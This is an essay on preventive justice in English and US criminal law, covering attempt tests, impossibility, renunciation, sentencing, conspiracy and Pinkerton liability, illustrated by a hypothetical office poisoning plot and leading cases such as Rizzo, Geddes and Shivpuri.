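# Preventive justice: how the law punishes attempts, plots, possession and preparation, and what an AI could do without force

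## How the law acts before harm is done

Legal scholars use the term "preventive justice" for the state's use of coercion to stop harm before it happens. Criminal law often punishes people after they have done harm, for killing or stealing, for example, but lawmakers have long made some conduct criminal even when no harm has been done. A person can commit a crime by attempting one and failing, by agreeing with a friend on a robbery that never takes place, or by keeping a forbidden substance in a cupboard.

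Lawyers use the term *inchoate* (unfinished) *offences* for attempting a crime, agreeing with others to commit one, or encouraging someone else to commit one. Each is a complete crime even if the intended crime never happens. A *possession offence* is the crime of having a forbidden thing, or of having a lawful thing for a forbidden purpose or without a good reason. A *preparatory offence* is the crime of getting ready to cause serious harm, at a stage too early to count as an attempt. These offences let the law act before harm is done, which matters because punishment can't undo a death. But they also punish people who have hurt nobody, some of whom never would have.

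### Conduct, mind and proof

A crime ordinarily requires both conduct and a mental element. The English judge William Blackstone defined a crime as "an act committed, or omitted, in violation of a public law", in the text reprinted in Tucker's 1803 American edition, *Blackstone's Commentaries*. A man who lies awake wishing his brother dead has therefore committed no crime, because he has not acted on the wish. The mental element, or *mens rea*, is what the accused must have intended, known or foreseen to be guilty. A driver who kills a child by pure accident lacks the mental element of murder. Lawmakers have dropped this requirement from some offences, mostly minor regulatory ones, which are known as strict liability offences.

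The textbook model of crime combines a harm, such as the death in a murder, with a blameworthy state of mind. Carvalho (2015), in *Book Review*, counts eight ways in which the legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner find that preventive offences depart from this model. When an offence doesn't require harm, guilt usually has to depend more on the person's state of mind. For example, someone buying rat poison may be running an errand or preparing a murder, and only their purpose distinguishes the two.

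The presumption of innocence requires the prosecution to prove each part of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. The accused need prove nothing, though some statutes make exceptions. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, thinks the presumption is also a kind of trust. *Prevention and the Limits of the Criminal Law* (Walen 2013), a review of the essay collection containing his argument, describes this broader sense. Until a court has convicted someone, officials must treat him as a person who will keep the law, and citizens of a liberal democracy must accept some risk that he won't. An offence that applies before harm is done can easily satisfy the narrow rule, because a prosecutor can prove beyond reasonable doubt that a man had a certain jar in his garage. It is harder to say whether making it a crime to have the jar is consistent with the trust Duff has in mind.

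The best-known account of what the state may make a crime is the harm principle of the philosopher John Stuart Mill. He argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people answer to society for conduct that damages the interests of others, but not for conduct that concerns only themselves. He wrote that "damage, or probability of damage" could justify interference, though neither always does. He also thought governments would abuse the power to prevent crime more readily than the power to punish it, since officials can fairly describe almost any freedom as making some crime easier.

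### A poisoning in seven stages

An office worker thinks of poisoning a colleague, reads about poisons, tells a friend, buys materials, makes a toxin, carries it to the office and uses it. Harm comes only at the last of these seven stages, but a court could convict him well before that. The table broadly outlines which kind of offence can first apply at each stage under English and US law.

| Stage | Offence that can first attach | Condition |
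|---|---|---|
| 1. Thinks of it | None | Thought without conduct is no crime |
| 2. Reads about it | None, for an ordinary murder | Some terrorism laws punish the collecting of certain information |
| 3. Tells a friend | Encouragement (in the US, solicitation) or conspiracy | He urges the friend to commit the crime, or the two agree to commit it; some US laws also require a step towards carrying out the agreement |
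| 4. Buys materials | Possession offence; preparatory offence | The law restricts the material, or his purpose makes having it a crime; preparatory offences mostly require a terrorist purpose |
| 5. Makes a toxin | Offence under the laws on biological weapons | He has no peaceful purpose for it |
| 6. Carries it to the office | Attempted murder | Courts differ on where preparing ends and trying begins, and some US courts would find an attempt earlier |
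| 7. Uses it | Murder | The colleague dies; if not, attempted murder and poisoning offences remain |

In the third row, telling a friend "I'm going to do it" is not in itself an inchoate offence, but it becomes one when the talk recruits somebody. A man who plans alone and keeps quiet usually commits no crime until the fourth stage. Even then, a prosecutor may have great trouble proving one if the man's materials are ordinary household goods.

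The friend, the shopkeeper, a librarian, and now an AI system he asks questions can learn of the plan at any of these stages, but none of them has the powers of the police.

### What an early offence adds, and what it costs

In England and the United States, police powers mostly depend on a suspected crime. To search a home, an officer generally needs grounds to believe it contains evidence of an offence. To arrest someone, the officer needs to suspect an offence, though English police may also arrest a person who is about to commit one. He can be charged only if what he has already done is a crime. Suppose the office worker's friend goes to the police after the materials arrive. If having them for that purpose is an offence, the police can ask a magistrate for a warrant, seize the materials, arrest the office worker and put him before a court that can keep him in custody. If it isn't, they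 can talk to him, watch him and warn the colleague, but they may have to let him go home.

UKRI's *Preventive Justice*, the public record of a research grant that Ashworth and Zedner held, lists these benefits along with a possible deterrent effect. It also lists the drawbacks that conduct that used to be lawful becomes unlawful and that the state may step in too soon. Whether it steps in too soon depends largely on the evidence. At the office door the police would find a man with a toxin in his bag, but at the buying stage they have a receipt, some reading and a friend's account of a conversation. These may be enough to prove what he possessed, and perhaps what he wanted, but they are much weaker evidence of what he would have done.

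Suppose a hundred people buy materials for a murder, and thirty of them would go through with it. Arresting all of them saves thirty victims but convicts seventy people who would have lost their nerve or changed their minds. Those seventy are *false positives*, people treated as dangerous who would have done no harm. Nobody knows the true proportion, and arrests don't reveal it, because nobody can see whether a person arrested at the fourth stage would have reached the seventh.

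Whether convicting the seventy is unjust depends on what they are guilty of. Petter Asp, a contributor to the essay volume, questions how much an early intention can justify, because he thinks a person may intend something without being ready to accept it as the result of his actions. Walen replies that this confuses entertaining an idea with forming an intention. Someone who has formed an intention, he argues, has committed himself, at least conditionally, even though he could still change his mind. Walen seems right about the concept, but a jury would have trouble telling the two apart, and the earlier the arrest, the less evidence it has.

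Mill had already considered the sale of poisons and found a way to get evidence without creating a new crime. Poisons have useful purposes, so he rejected a ban, and he thought demanding a doctor's certificate every time would make honest purchases costly and sometimes impossible. He proposed a label warning of the danger, and a register in which the seller would enter the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quantity and the purpose the buyer gave. Buyers without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. These rules would delay honest buyers by a few minutes, and a poisoner could still buy, but there would be a record of the purchase.

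### Punishing, stopping and restricting

People use the word "prevention" for three different things that need different justifications.

One way the law acts before harm is done is by punishing past conduct, as when a court convicts the office worker of making the toxin. The prosecution must prove what he did, and the sentence should be in proportion to it.

Stopping a present danger, unlike punishment, requires no trial or finding of guilt. If a woman sees a colleague tip something dangerous into a cup, she may knock it out of his hand, and she would be right to do so even if he were sleepwalking. Mill held that private citizens, too, may interfere when they see someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime". Walen accepts force based on a prediction only when the harm is imminent and there is no alternative.

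The third is restricting a person for predicted danger. A judge who thinks the office worker is likely to try again bars him from the building or orders his detention. The judge may have only an estimate of what he will do, without a proven crime or a cup in his hand. Modern preventive orders, which restrict people and make it a crime to breach the restriction, rest on such estimates.

The borders are blurred in practice. A conviction for possession formally punishes past conduct, but the offence exists because of what the person might do next. Punishment is also partly meant to prevent future crime. Blackstone called it "a precaution against future offences of the same kind" and left atonement to God. Frederick Schauer, a legal theorist who also wrote for the essay volume, goes further, arguing that criminal punishment and preventive detention differ only in degree, in their procedures and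 in the proof they demand. He sees no clear reason to think detention would be the worse choice if we could be as certain of a future crime as a jury must be of a past one.

Walen objects that this leaves out choice, because a person in preventive detention, unlike a convicted person, has not yet chosen to do wrong. Walen thinks it is disrespectful to presume that he will, however good the prediction. The philosopher Victor Tadros used to agree with this but now doubts it. He gives the case of a man known for racism, violence and poor self-control who asks for a bed on a freezing night at a hostel where most of the residents are black. The woman at the door has good reason to fear that he will attack someone, but he may fall seriously ill if she turns him away. Tadros thinks we would support her refusal, and at least as readily if the man were responsible for his actions as if he were psychotic.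 On this view, being a responsible adult gives the man no special protection against action based on a prediction, since he could have avoided being a threat by judging better and controlling himself.

Walen answers that the woman owes her residents a duty that she does not owe equally to the stranger, while the state owes the detainee as much concern as it owes his possible victims. He adds that the case relies on the man's record. If the man had ugly opinions but no history of violence, the refusal would seem harder to justify. One could also say that refusing someone shelter is less serious than locking him up, although the cold that night makes the difference smaller.

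Walen holds that if the police can watch a dangerous person, and will probably catch him committing an inchoate crime before he hurts anyone, they must do that rather than detain him on a prediction. Attempt and conspiracy laws make this waiting possible. But if a legislature criminalises something as slight as reading, waiting for a crime is hardly different from acting on the prediction.

### An old practice and a recent project

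Ashworth and Zedner shaped much of the field as it is today. From August 2010 to July 2013 they ran a publicly funded study at Oxford, which the University of Oxford's *Preventive Justice Project* page describes as an attempt to work out principles to guide and limit the state's use of coercion for prevention. Scholars had written at length about why and how far the state may punish, but much less about preventive coercion, except in relation to terrorism. The study covered police stop-and-search powers, detention before trial, preventive offences, indeterminate sentences for "dangerous" offenders, quarantine and immigration control. It produced the essay volume that Walen reviewed and a monograph by Ashworth and Zedner (2014), *Preventive Justice*.

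Hulme's 2018 York thesis, *Preventive Justice*, quotes definitions from a 2013 essay volume and from the monograph that shares the thesis's title. The essay volume defines preventive justice as the criminal law, and similar tools, that states use to prevent or reduce the risk of future harm. Its examples are making ordinarily harmless conduct a crime so that the authorities can step in early, incapacitating suspected future wrongdoers, and lengthening sentences because of predicted conduct. In the monograph, the goal is to reduce harmful or potentially harmful behaviour significantly, or to a tolerable level. The word "tolerable" matters because a state that aimed at no harm at all would have no reason to stop adding powers. Hulme calls measures outside the criminal law "pre-emption", and one of his examples, a 2012 Home Office advertising campaign about sexual consent, involved no coercion.

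Ashworth and Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people, but they argue that it also has a duty of justice to respect the rights of those it restrains. They worry that protection usually takes priority. They propose several safeguards, including a public hearing before the state uses a preventive power and a rule that it choose the least restrictive alternative that will work. Carvalho admires their book but complains that they borrow the principles of punishment as if these were sound, and so never ask whether some of the trouble with prevention comes from the liberal model of criminal law itself.

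Carvalho credits them with rejecting the idea that prevention is a modern aberration. English justices were practising it centuries ago. An old legal text on *Surety for the Peace*, with citations going back to the reign of Henry VII, describes the procedure. A person swore before a justice that he was afraid of someone, and the justice could order the second person to find sureties, people who would guarantee his good behaviour. "Binding over to keep the peace" grew out of this procedure. English courts still use it, and it requires no conviction. Blackstone thought such preventive justice "preferable in all respects to punishing justice".

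Many scholars nonetheless see a change of pace from about 2000. A *Book review* (2015) of the monograph calls inchoate offences, possession offences and binding over long-standing examples of the preventive impulse, but finds that the impulse intensified over the previous two decades. Hulme finds that the British government had vastly more means of watching and controlling people it thought dangerous in 2014 than in 1999, and many more offences to charge them with. Duff, in *A Criminal Law for Citizens*, refers to 1,750 new offences since 1997. Many attach a penalty to breaking an administrative rule, but he also describes an ever wider range of "ancillary" offences, which punish conduct that might contribute to a crime or hinder its detection. These accounts cover the powers on the statute book and give little evidence of how often police and prosecutors use them.

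## Attempt and the line between preparing and trying

Attempt is the most general of the inchoate offences, because a person can attempt almost any serious crime. In *Rex v. Scofield* (1784) an English court held that prosecutors could charge a man who had tried and failed to burn down a house. Within about twenty years, lawyers in England and America regarded it as settled that trying to commit a crime is itself a crime.

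To be guilty of an attempt, a person must intend to commit the full crime and must have gone far enough towards committing it. Judges mostly agree about the intent, but they have never settled how far the person must go.

### What the person must intend

English lawyers usually take their definition of the intent needed for an attempt from *R v Mohan*, a Court of Appeal case from the 1970s. Lord Justice James described that intent as a decision to bring about the crime, so far as that lies within the accused's power, whether or not he desires the result. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, adds that a person can intend something he thinks unlikely. He borrows the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss. If the assassin hits, he has killed intentionally, since otherwise anyone could take such shots with impunity. By the same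 reasoning, an office worker who doubts that his homemade toxin will work can still be trying to kill.

Attempted murder has a stricter mental element than murder. In England, a person who intends only to cause serious injury is guilty of murder if the victim dies, but attempted murder requires an intent to kill.

Most American courts are equally strict, though Colorado is an exception, according to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's draft *Recommendations for Chapter 3 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2017). A driver who speeds past pedestrians for the thrill of it may be guilty of manslaughter if he kills one of them, but he has not attempted to kill the ones he missed. Courts reason that trying to do something implies aiming at it, and that without the rule every dangerous act could become a serious felony.

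American courts are less strict about the mental state required for the circumstances of a crime. Suppose killing a police officer is a special offence that requires only recklessness about whether the victim is an officer. A man who tries to kill an officer, recklessly taking him for a security guard, is guilty of attempting the special offence, although he never meant to kill an officer.

Proving intent is harder than defining it. The trial judge in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case, told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, so they had to judge by what he did and said. The conduct in an attempt is therefore evidence that the person meant what the prosecution claims, as well as a step closer to the harm.

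### The rival tests

In a complete attempt, the person does everything he planned and still fails. A gunman who shoots and misses is the usual example, and everyone agrees that he is guilty. The difficulty is with people who stop, or are stopped, before they finish.

The latest point at which the law could draw the line is the *last act*, when nothing remains for the person to do. *People v. Murray*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1859, came close to this. Murray declared that he would marry his niece, which would have been incest, then eloped with her and asked someone to fetch a magistrate. The court held that all of this was preparation, and that there could be no attempt until the couple stood before the magistrate, ready to take their vows. No English or American jurisdiction now insists on the last act, because the police could not then arrest a gunman until he had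 fired.

The most influential of the older American tests is *dangerous proximity*, which the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes developed around 1900. A court asks how close the person came to success, and weighs the seriousness of the crime, the uncertainty of the result and the alarm the conduct would cause. An attempt can begin earlier when the crime is more serious. Holmes thought the great harm poison does could justify this in *Commonwealth v. Kennedy* (1897), where the accused had put rat poison on another man's moustache cup.

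*People v. Rizzo* (1927) shows how late a court can draw the line between preparing and trying. Rizzo and three other men, two of them with guns, drove around New York looking for a man they believed would be carrying a payroll. The police grew suspicious and arrested them before they found him. New York's highest court praised the police but reversed the conviction for attempted robbery. It held that without a victim in sight, the men had not come dangerously near to robbing anyone.

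In *Jones v. United States* (1978) the same test led to a conviction. A gang disguised as construction workers and armed with shotguns set out for a bank, having rehearsed the day before. When the police stepped in, one man was a block from the bank and another was no more than four blocks away. The District of Columbia's appeal court held that this was an attempt. The difference from *Rizzo* seems to be that this gang knew where to find their target.

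The *indispensable element* test can also explain *Rizzo*. Under this test, a person has not committed an attempt while he still lacks something he needs for the crime, such as a weapon or an accomplice's help. The test is easy to apply but can give odd results. A man with a loaded gun who still needs a friend to unlock a door has not committed an attempt, however determined he is.

Under the *probable desistance* test, the court asks whether the person would probably have gone on to commit the crime if nobody had interrupted him. This question matters for the false positives described earlier, the people who would have lost their nerve. But judges have no figures on how many would-be robbers turn back at a given point. The drafters of the Model Penal Code complained that in practice judges look only at how near the person was to completing the crime and infer from that whether he would have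 gone on.

The *unequivocality* test instead limits the evidence. The court disregards anything the person said or wrote, and if the conduct alone has only one reasonable explanation, there is an attempt. This protects people from being convicted over boasts and careless talk, but it also means a court can acquit someone who has confessed in detail to a plan he was halfway through carrying out.

### The Model Penal Code's substantial step

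The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. One form of attempt under section 5.01 is a "substantial step", by act or omission, in "a course of conduct planned to culminate in his commission of the crime". The step must be "strongly corroborative" of the criminal purpose, a condition the drafters added to reduce the risk of convicting innocent people. A court can still consider a confession, provided the conduct is not wholly ambiguous in itself.

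The section then lists conduct that can be enough if it strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. Examples include lying in wait, searching for or following the intended victim, scouting the place, and having materials that serve no lawful purpose in the circumstances. Conduct usually counts as an attempt earlier under the Code than under the older tests, because a court applying the Code considers how much the person has already done rather than mainly how much he still has to do.

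The Commission compares the tests using a story by the law professor Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley. Ray, a locksmith, decides to rob a safe he once worked on in a coin shop. He visits the shop to check that the safe is still there and tells a friend what he has decided. The visit is probably enough for an attempt under the Code but not under the older tests. Later Ray makes a special tool to crack the safe and drives to the shop. His friend has told the police, who arrest him when he gets out of his car. By then he would probably be guilty under nearly any of the tests.

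The Tennessee Supreme Court applied the Code's wording to a poisoning plot in *State v. Reeves* (1996). Two twelve-year-old girls agreed to kill their teacher, and one of them brought rat poison to school in her purse. The teacher found both girls leaning over her desk, with the purse beside her coffee cup. Tennessee courts had once sharply distinguished "mere preparation" from the act itself, and under that rule the girls could have argued that they had only prepared, because they never touched the coffee. But the legislature had since adopted the substantial step test, and the court upheld the finding of attempted murder. It held that a jury may find a substantial step when someone has materials for a crime at or near the scene and no lawful use for them there.

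The table applies each test to the office worker's seven stages. The last four are buying materials (4), making a toxin (5), carrying it to the office (6) and using it (7). The entries are estimates, because courts decide these cases on their particular facts.

| Test | When the attempt probably begins | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Last act | Stage 7, once the toxin is in the cup | He has nothing left to do |
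| Dangerous proximity | Stage 6, near or inside the office | The harm is grave, and he knows where to find his victim |
| Indispensable element | Stage 5 at the earliest | Until then he has no poison; if the colleague is away, a court might wait longer |
| Probable desistance | Stage 6 | A court would probably infer that a man who brings poison to work will use it |
| Unequivocality | Stage 7, as he reaches for the cup | A silent film of the earlier stages would not show what he meant to do, or to whom |
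| Substantial step | Stage 4 or 5 | Making a toxin with no lawful use strongly supports the charge; buying household goods may not |
| More than merely preparatory (England) | Late in stage 6, or stage 7 | English courts distinguish getting ready from actually trying |

The Code's earlier line follows from the subjectivist view of attempts, which holds that the law should respond mainly to a person's choice to commit a crime. The official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Part I. Criminal Attempt* takes this view, arguing that conduct harmless in itself can, together with the person's intent, show that he is dangerous. Objectivists prefer a later line because they think the law should respond to dangerous acts that an onlooker could recognise as dangerous. They also argue that a later line gives people time to change their minds.

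When the Commission surveyed the states, twenty-four had codes built on the substantial step test, and the federal appeal courts had adopted it too. California, New York, Massachusetts and Wisconsin kept tests closer to the older ones. But the wording a state adopts may matter less than how its judges read it. In *Collier v. State* (2006), an Indiana man had repeatedly told a neighbour that he would kill his wife. He drove to her workplace with an ice pick, a box cutter and binoculars, parked outside the door she would leave by, and fell asleep or passed out. Indiana uses the substantial step test, and the Code lists lying in wait as an example of such a step. The appeal court still held that this was not an attempt, because he had not come dangerously near to killing her.

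The textbook chapter *§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts* notes that courts accept conduct further from the crime when the threatened harm is serious or the proof of intent is strong, and that states rarely rely on a single test. The tests may also have the opposite effect on jurors from the one lawmakers expected. In experiments, mock jurors were more willing to convict under a proximity test than under the substantial step test.

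### "More than merely preparatory"

In England and Wales, Parliament replaced the judge-made tests with section 1 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*. A person is guilty if, "with intent to commit an offence", he "does an act which is more than merely preparatory" to committing it. The judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a jury to find such an act, and the jury decides whether there was one. The Act contains no list of examples like the Code's, so the appeal courts have worked out its meaning.

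In *R v Gullefer* (1990), a man had bet £18 on a greyhound that was losing. He jumped onto the track and waved his arms to distract the dogs, hoping that the stewards would declare "no race" and the bookmaker would have to return his stake. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted theft because he had not yet asked the bookmaker for the money. The judges thought an attempt begins when a person moves from preparing the crime to carrying it out, even if he has not reached the last act needed to complete it.

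In a case decided the following year, Campbell had planned to rob a sub-post office. The police knew of the plan, were watching, and arrested him within a yard of the door. He was carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note, and he admitted he had meant to rob the place but claimed to have changed his mind. The court quashed his conviction for attempted robbery, chiefly because he had never gone inside. The American gang in *Jones* had been farther away, a block or more from their bank.

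In *R v Geddes* (1996), a teacher found a man in the boys' lavatories of a school in Brighton, where he had no right to be. He ran off, and the police later found his rucksack, which held a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape. The jury concluded that he had meant to kidnap a pupil. The Court of Appeal did not doubt his intention but quashed the conviction for attempted false imprisonment, because he had never spoken to or approached a child. The judges distinguished a person who has tried to commit an offence from one who has only equipped himself or got into position to do so.

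*Campbell* and *Geddes* are alarming for anyone who wants to prevent crimes. To convict Campbell of attempted robbery, the police might have had to let a man they believed was armed walk into a post office among staff and customers. To convict Geddes of attempted kidnap, someone would have had to wait until he approached a child. The Model Penal Code's drafters called this an insoluble dilemma for the police, who risk the crime if they wait and may have no charge if they act early.

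The problem is smaller than it looks, because the police can stop a man even if he can't be convicted of an attempt, and English law has separate offences for carrying weapons and imitation guns. But Geddes went free, and it isn't obvious what other charge would have come close to matching the seriousness of his plan.

The 1981 Act also abolished two older offences that had allowed the law to intervene early. One was the common-law offence of procuring materials for a crime, which could have covered the office worker at stage 4. The other allowed the police to arrest "suspected persons" for loitering with intent. In the same Act, Parliament filled one small gap by making it an offence to interfere with a vehicle intending that someone should steal it, steal from it or take it without consent. The prosecution need not prove which of these the person had in mind, and the maximum prison term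 is three months. Later Parliaments have filled larger gaps for particular dangers, most notably with section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which covers much earlier preparation for terrorist acts.

### The Law Commission's proposal and retreat

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thought cases like *Geddes* had narrowed the 1981 Act too far. In a 2007 consultation paper it proposed replacing section 1 with two offences. "Attempt" would cover only people who had reached the last acts needed for the crime. A new offence of "criminal preparation" would cover people who had not got that far but whose preparations were already part of carrying out the plan. Both would require intent to commit the full crime and carry the same maximum sentence as before.

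Besides catching people like Geddes, the proposed preparation offence would let juries convict under an accurate label. Everyday English separates trying from getting ready, and jurors asked to convict a man of attempted kidnap when he has not approached anyone may feel that the label is false.

But the new offence would have needed its own boundary, between preparation that is part of carrying out the plan and preparation that is not, and that boundary is no clearer than the existing one. Buying rope would probably fall outside the offence and entering the school with it inside, but it is hard to place a man who drives past the school to see when the children leave. Critics also doubted that someone who had only prepared should face the same maximum sentence as someone who had nearly succeeded. The proposal did not win enough support in consultation, and in its 2009 report the Commission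 dropped it and left the courts to interpret the existing wording.

The Commission kept a narrower recommendation about omissions. Section 1 requires that a person "does an act", so a parent who sets out to starve a child to death but is stopped in time may not be guilty of attempted murder. The Commission wanted the offence to cover people who fail to act when they have a duty to. Parliament has not changed the section.

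### Attempting the impossible

A pickpocket who puts her hand into an empty pocket can't steal anything, but courts have long held that she is guilty of attempted theft. By contrast, a man who sells whiskey in the mistaken belief that Prohibition is still in force has attempted no crime, because the sale is lawful.

The hard cases lie between these, where the person's aim is criminal but some fact makes the act legal. Hunters have shot stuffed deer out of season, and people have bought goods they wrongly believed to be stolen. American courts once divided over such cases. In 1906 New York's highest court held that buying goods one wrongly believes are stolen is not an attempt to receive stolen goods, and in 1961 California's held that it is. As the Commission points out, a lawyer can describe the same event either way. If a man shoots a corpse he believes to be alive, his lawyer will argue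 that shooting a corpse can never be murder, and the prosecutor will reply that it would have been murder if the facts had been as the man believed.

The prosecutor's approach has mostly prevailed. Under the Model Penal Code and section 1 of the English Act, courts judge the accused on the facts as he believed them to be. The House of Lords, then the highest English court, resisted at first. In *Anderton v Ryan* (1985) it quashed the conviction of a woman who had bought a video recorder she believed was stolen, though nobody could prove it was. A year later, in *R v Shivpuri*, it overruled *Ryan* and upheld a man's conviction for an attempted drug offence. He had agreed to receive a suitcase and distribute what he took to be heroin or cannabis, but the packets held snuff or some similar harmless vegetable matter. Lord Bridge, who had been in the majority in *Ryan*, wrote the leading speech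 and admitted the mistake.

The reasoning is subjectivist. The District of Columbia's appeal court considered a man who thought he was arranging to meet a child but was writing to an undercover officer. It observed that his conduct, intent and dangerousness were the same as if the child had been real. An objectivist would be more troubled by the case of the woman who bought a video recorder. Nobody could show that it was stolen, and only her own admission made the purchase criminal.

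A few attempts, such as trying to kill someone by witchcraft, are so hopeless that hardly anyone thinks them worth punishing. American courts tend to exclude them, and the Commission's draft would do so by requiring conduct "reasonably adapted" to the crime. German courts may reduce the punishment or impose none when the person grossly misunderstood what he was doing. The English Act has no such exception, so prosecutors must use their judgement. None of these rules would help the office worker who mistook icing sugar for a toxin, because he made an ordinary mistake of fact.

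### Changing one's mind

Drawing the line between preparation and attempt early makes it more likely that the police will arrest somebody who would have turned back. The Model Penal Code's drafters partly addressed this by adding a defence of renunciation. A person who has taken a substantial step escapes conviction for the attempt if he gives up completely and voluntarily, or prevents the crime. Giving up because a police car has appeared does not count, nor does postponing the crime until a better day or choosing another victim.

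In Germany an attempt begins when a person takes a direct and immediate step towards the offence, judged by his own plan. Obtaining the tools is not enough. Section 24 of the Penal Code frees him from punishment for the attempt if he voluntarily stops. If he has already done all he thinks necessary to complete the crime, he must prevent the result, though an earnest effort to prevent it is enough when the crime would have failed anyway. German lawyers sometimes call the rule a golden bridge back to lawful life, since an offender would have less reason to stop if he faced the same punishment either way.

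English law has no such defence. Once an act is more than merely preparatory, the person is guilty, and a change of heart can only reduce the sentence. English law partly makes up for this by drawing the line late, so a person like Campbell can turn round at the door without having committed an attempt.

Suppose the office worker tips the toxin into his colleague's coffee, then is overcome by shame and knocks the cup to the floor before she drinks. In England he is guilty of attempted murder. In Germany, or in an American state with the Code's defence, he is not, although he may still be guilty of making or possessing the toxin. The German rule is better for the colleague because it gives him a reason to knock the cup over. Perhaps few people know the rule or would think of it at such a moment, but it can also be defended on the ground that someone who stops of his own accord has shown that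 his intention was weaker than his earlier conduct suggested.

### How courts sentence attempts

Under the English Act, an attempt carries the same maximum penalty as the full offence. A life sentence is mandatory for murder, but for attempted murder it is only the maximum. Judges usually give a lighter sentence for an attempt than for the completed crime, especially when the person was stopped early or nobody came to harm.

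The Model Penal Code grades an attempt at the same level as the completed crime, except that an attempt at the most serious class of felony is graded one level lower. The drafters chose this rule because they focused on the offender, who is as dangerous when his gun jams as when it fires. Most states adopted other parts of the Code but rejected this one. California, for example, generally sets the prison term for an attempt at half the term for the completed crime. German judges can choose whether to reduce the sentence for an attempt.

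### What lay people would punish

Robinson and Darley tested whether the public shares the Code's view in a study published in their 1995 book, *Justice, Liability, and Blame*. They gave members of the public versions of the locksmith story that differed in how far Ray got with his plan. For each version, respondents chose an outcome on a scale from no criminal liability, through liability without punishment and increasing prison terms, to death. They assigned little or no punishment when Ray had only scouted the shop, much more when he was close to opening the safe, and the most when he had carried out the theft. These judgements look closer to Holmes's than to those of the Code's drafters.

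Robinson and Darley (1998) returned to the question in *Objectivist vs. Subjectivist Views of Criminality* and drew a more qualified conclusion. Lay people broadly agreed with the modern codes about the minimum needed for some criminal liability, but they preferred the older view of how much punishment a person deserves, in which closeness to the harm, and the harm itself, matter a great deal. The findings therefore conflict more with the Code's approach to sentencing than with its early threshold for liability. A legislature that wanted to follow public opinion could make scouting the shop a crime, but only a minor one. The Law Commission's preparation offence, with its high maximum sentence, would fit these opinions only if judges used the lower part of the range.

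Public opinion does not settle what is just, but Robinson and Darley argue that people are less willing to respect and obey a criminal law that departs from their sense of justice. A more serious limit is that the stories presented Ray's decision as a fact. A jury is seldom that certain. It has to infer the decision from a visit to a shop and a friend's testimony, and someone who would punish a man known to be planning a robbery might well hesitate to punish one who only seems to be.

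## Conspiracy, encouragement and undercover operations

Campbell, whom the police arrested a yard from a post office door, was not guilty of attempted robbery. If he had agreed with a friend to rob it, both would have been guilty of conspiracy from the moment they agreed, even if neither did anything more. English law makes people who plan a crime together liable at a much earlier stage than a person who acts alone.

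### What counts as an agreement

Under section 1 of the *Criminal Law Act 1977*, a person is guilty of conspiracy if he agrees with "any other person or persons" on a course of conduct that, carried out as they intend, will necessarily involve an offence by at least one of them. The others need not commit the offence themselves. If the office worker's friend agrees to phone the colleague to get her away from her desk while the office worker poisons her coffee, both have conspired to murder her.

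The Crown Prosecution Service's *Inchoate offences*, its guidance for English prosecutors, treats the agreement as the criminal act in a conspiracy, so the parties can be guilty before anyone acts on it. Someone who repents and withdraws straight afterwards is still guilty, but may get a lighter sentence. The parties must have communicated, since two people who privately want the same thing have not agreed on it, but the agreement can be informal. A model jury direction from the Judicial Commission of NSW, in Australia, explains that people can agree by words or conduct without anyone saying "I agree".

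Negotiating is not enough for a conspiracy. If the friend says he might help but wants to know what he would get for it, the two have probably not conspired, because an important term is still open. An agreement can be a conspiracy even if it depends on a condition. In *R v Jackson* (1985), the defendants agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if a court convicted him of burglary, hoping that he would then get a lighter sentence. They were guilty of conspiring to pervert the course of justice.

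A strict mental element partly makes up for how little conduct conspiracy requires. A person can be guilty of some crimes without knowing a relevant fact, but to be guilty of conspiring to commit them, he and at least one other party must intend or know that the fact will exist. In *R v Saik* (2006), the House of Lords quashed the conspiracy conviction of a man who ran a bureau de change and had only suspected that the cash he handled came from crime. Reasonable grounds for suspicion would have been enough for the laundering offence itself.

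Section 2 exempts a person who agrees only with a spouse or civil partner, a child under the age of criminal responsibility, or the intended victim. But a wife who agrees only with her husband is still guilty if she knows that he is plotting with others and she intends to join them.

### Whether anyone has to act

The United States has a general federal conspiracy statute, section 371 of the federal criminal code, and many special ones. Under section 371, at least one conspirator must also "do any act to effect the object of the conspiracy", which lawyers call an *overt act*. That act counts for the whole group, and it can be lawful in itself, like buying a road map.

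In *Whitfield v. United States* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that prosecutors do not have to prove an overt act to convict someone of conspiring to launder money. The defendants sat on the board of Greater Ministries International Church, which had taken in more than $400 million, largely by promising investors double their money within a year and a half. The trial judge refused to tell the jury that it must find an overt act, and the jury convicted them. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions because the agreement alone was enough at common law, and Congress had not changed that rule for money laundering or drug conspiracies, although it had written an overt act requirement into section 371 and at least 22 other current statutes.

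Whether the law required an overt act can hardly have mattered to the people who had lost their savings, since the defendants had done much more than talk. The requirement matters when the police step in early, because it gives conspirators a little time to reconsider and gives the jury some evidence besides a conversation. But an overt act can be as ordinary as buying a road map, which people do for many reasons, so the protection is slight compared with the "substantial step" that the Model Penal Code requires for an attempt.

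### Answering for a partner's crimes

Walter and Daniel Pinkerton were brothers who dealt illegally in whiskey. Walter alone committed the tax offences in their indictment, some of them while Daniel was in prison for other crimes. The jury still convicted Daniel of conspiracy and six of the tax offences, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946). The majority reasoned that partners in crime act for each other, so each is guilty of the offences another commits in furtherance of the conspiracy, even if he did not know of them. A conspirator is not guilty of an offence that did not further the plan, that fell outside its scope, or that he could not reasonably have foreseen as its necessary or natural consequence. He can also withdraw from the conspiracy, but he must do something to show it.

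A person can be guilty of aiding and abetting without having agreed to anything, but he must knowingly help with the particular crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice manual section *2482. Pinkerton Vs. Aiding And Abetting*. Under Pinkerton liability, a conspirator like Daniel need not help at all. Justice Wiley Rutledge objected in dissent that the Court was either convicting one man of another's crime or punishing him twice for the same agreement.

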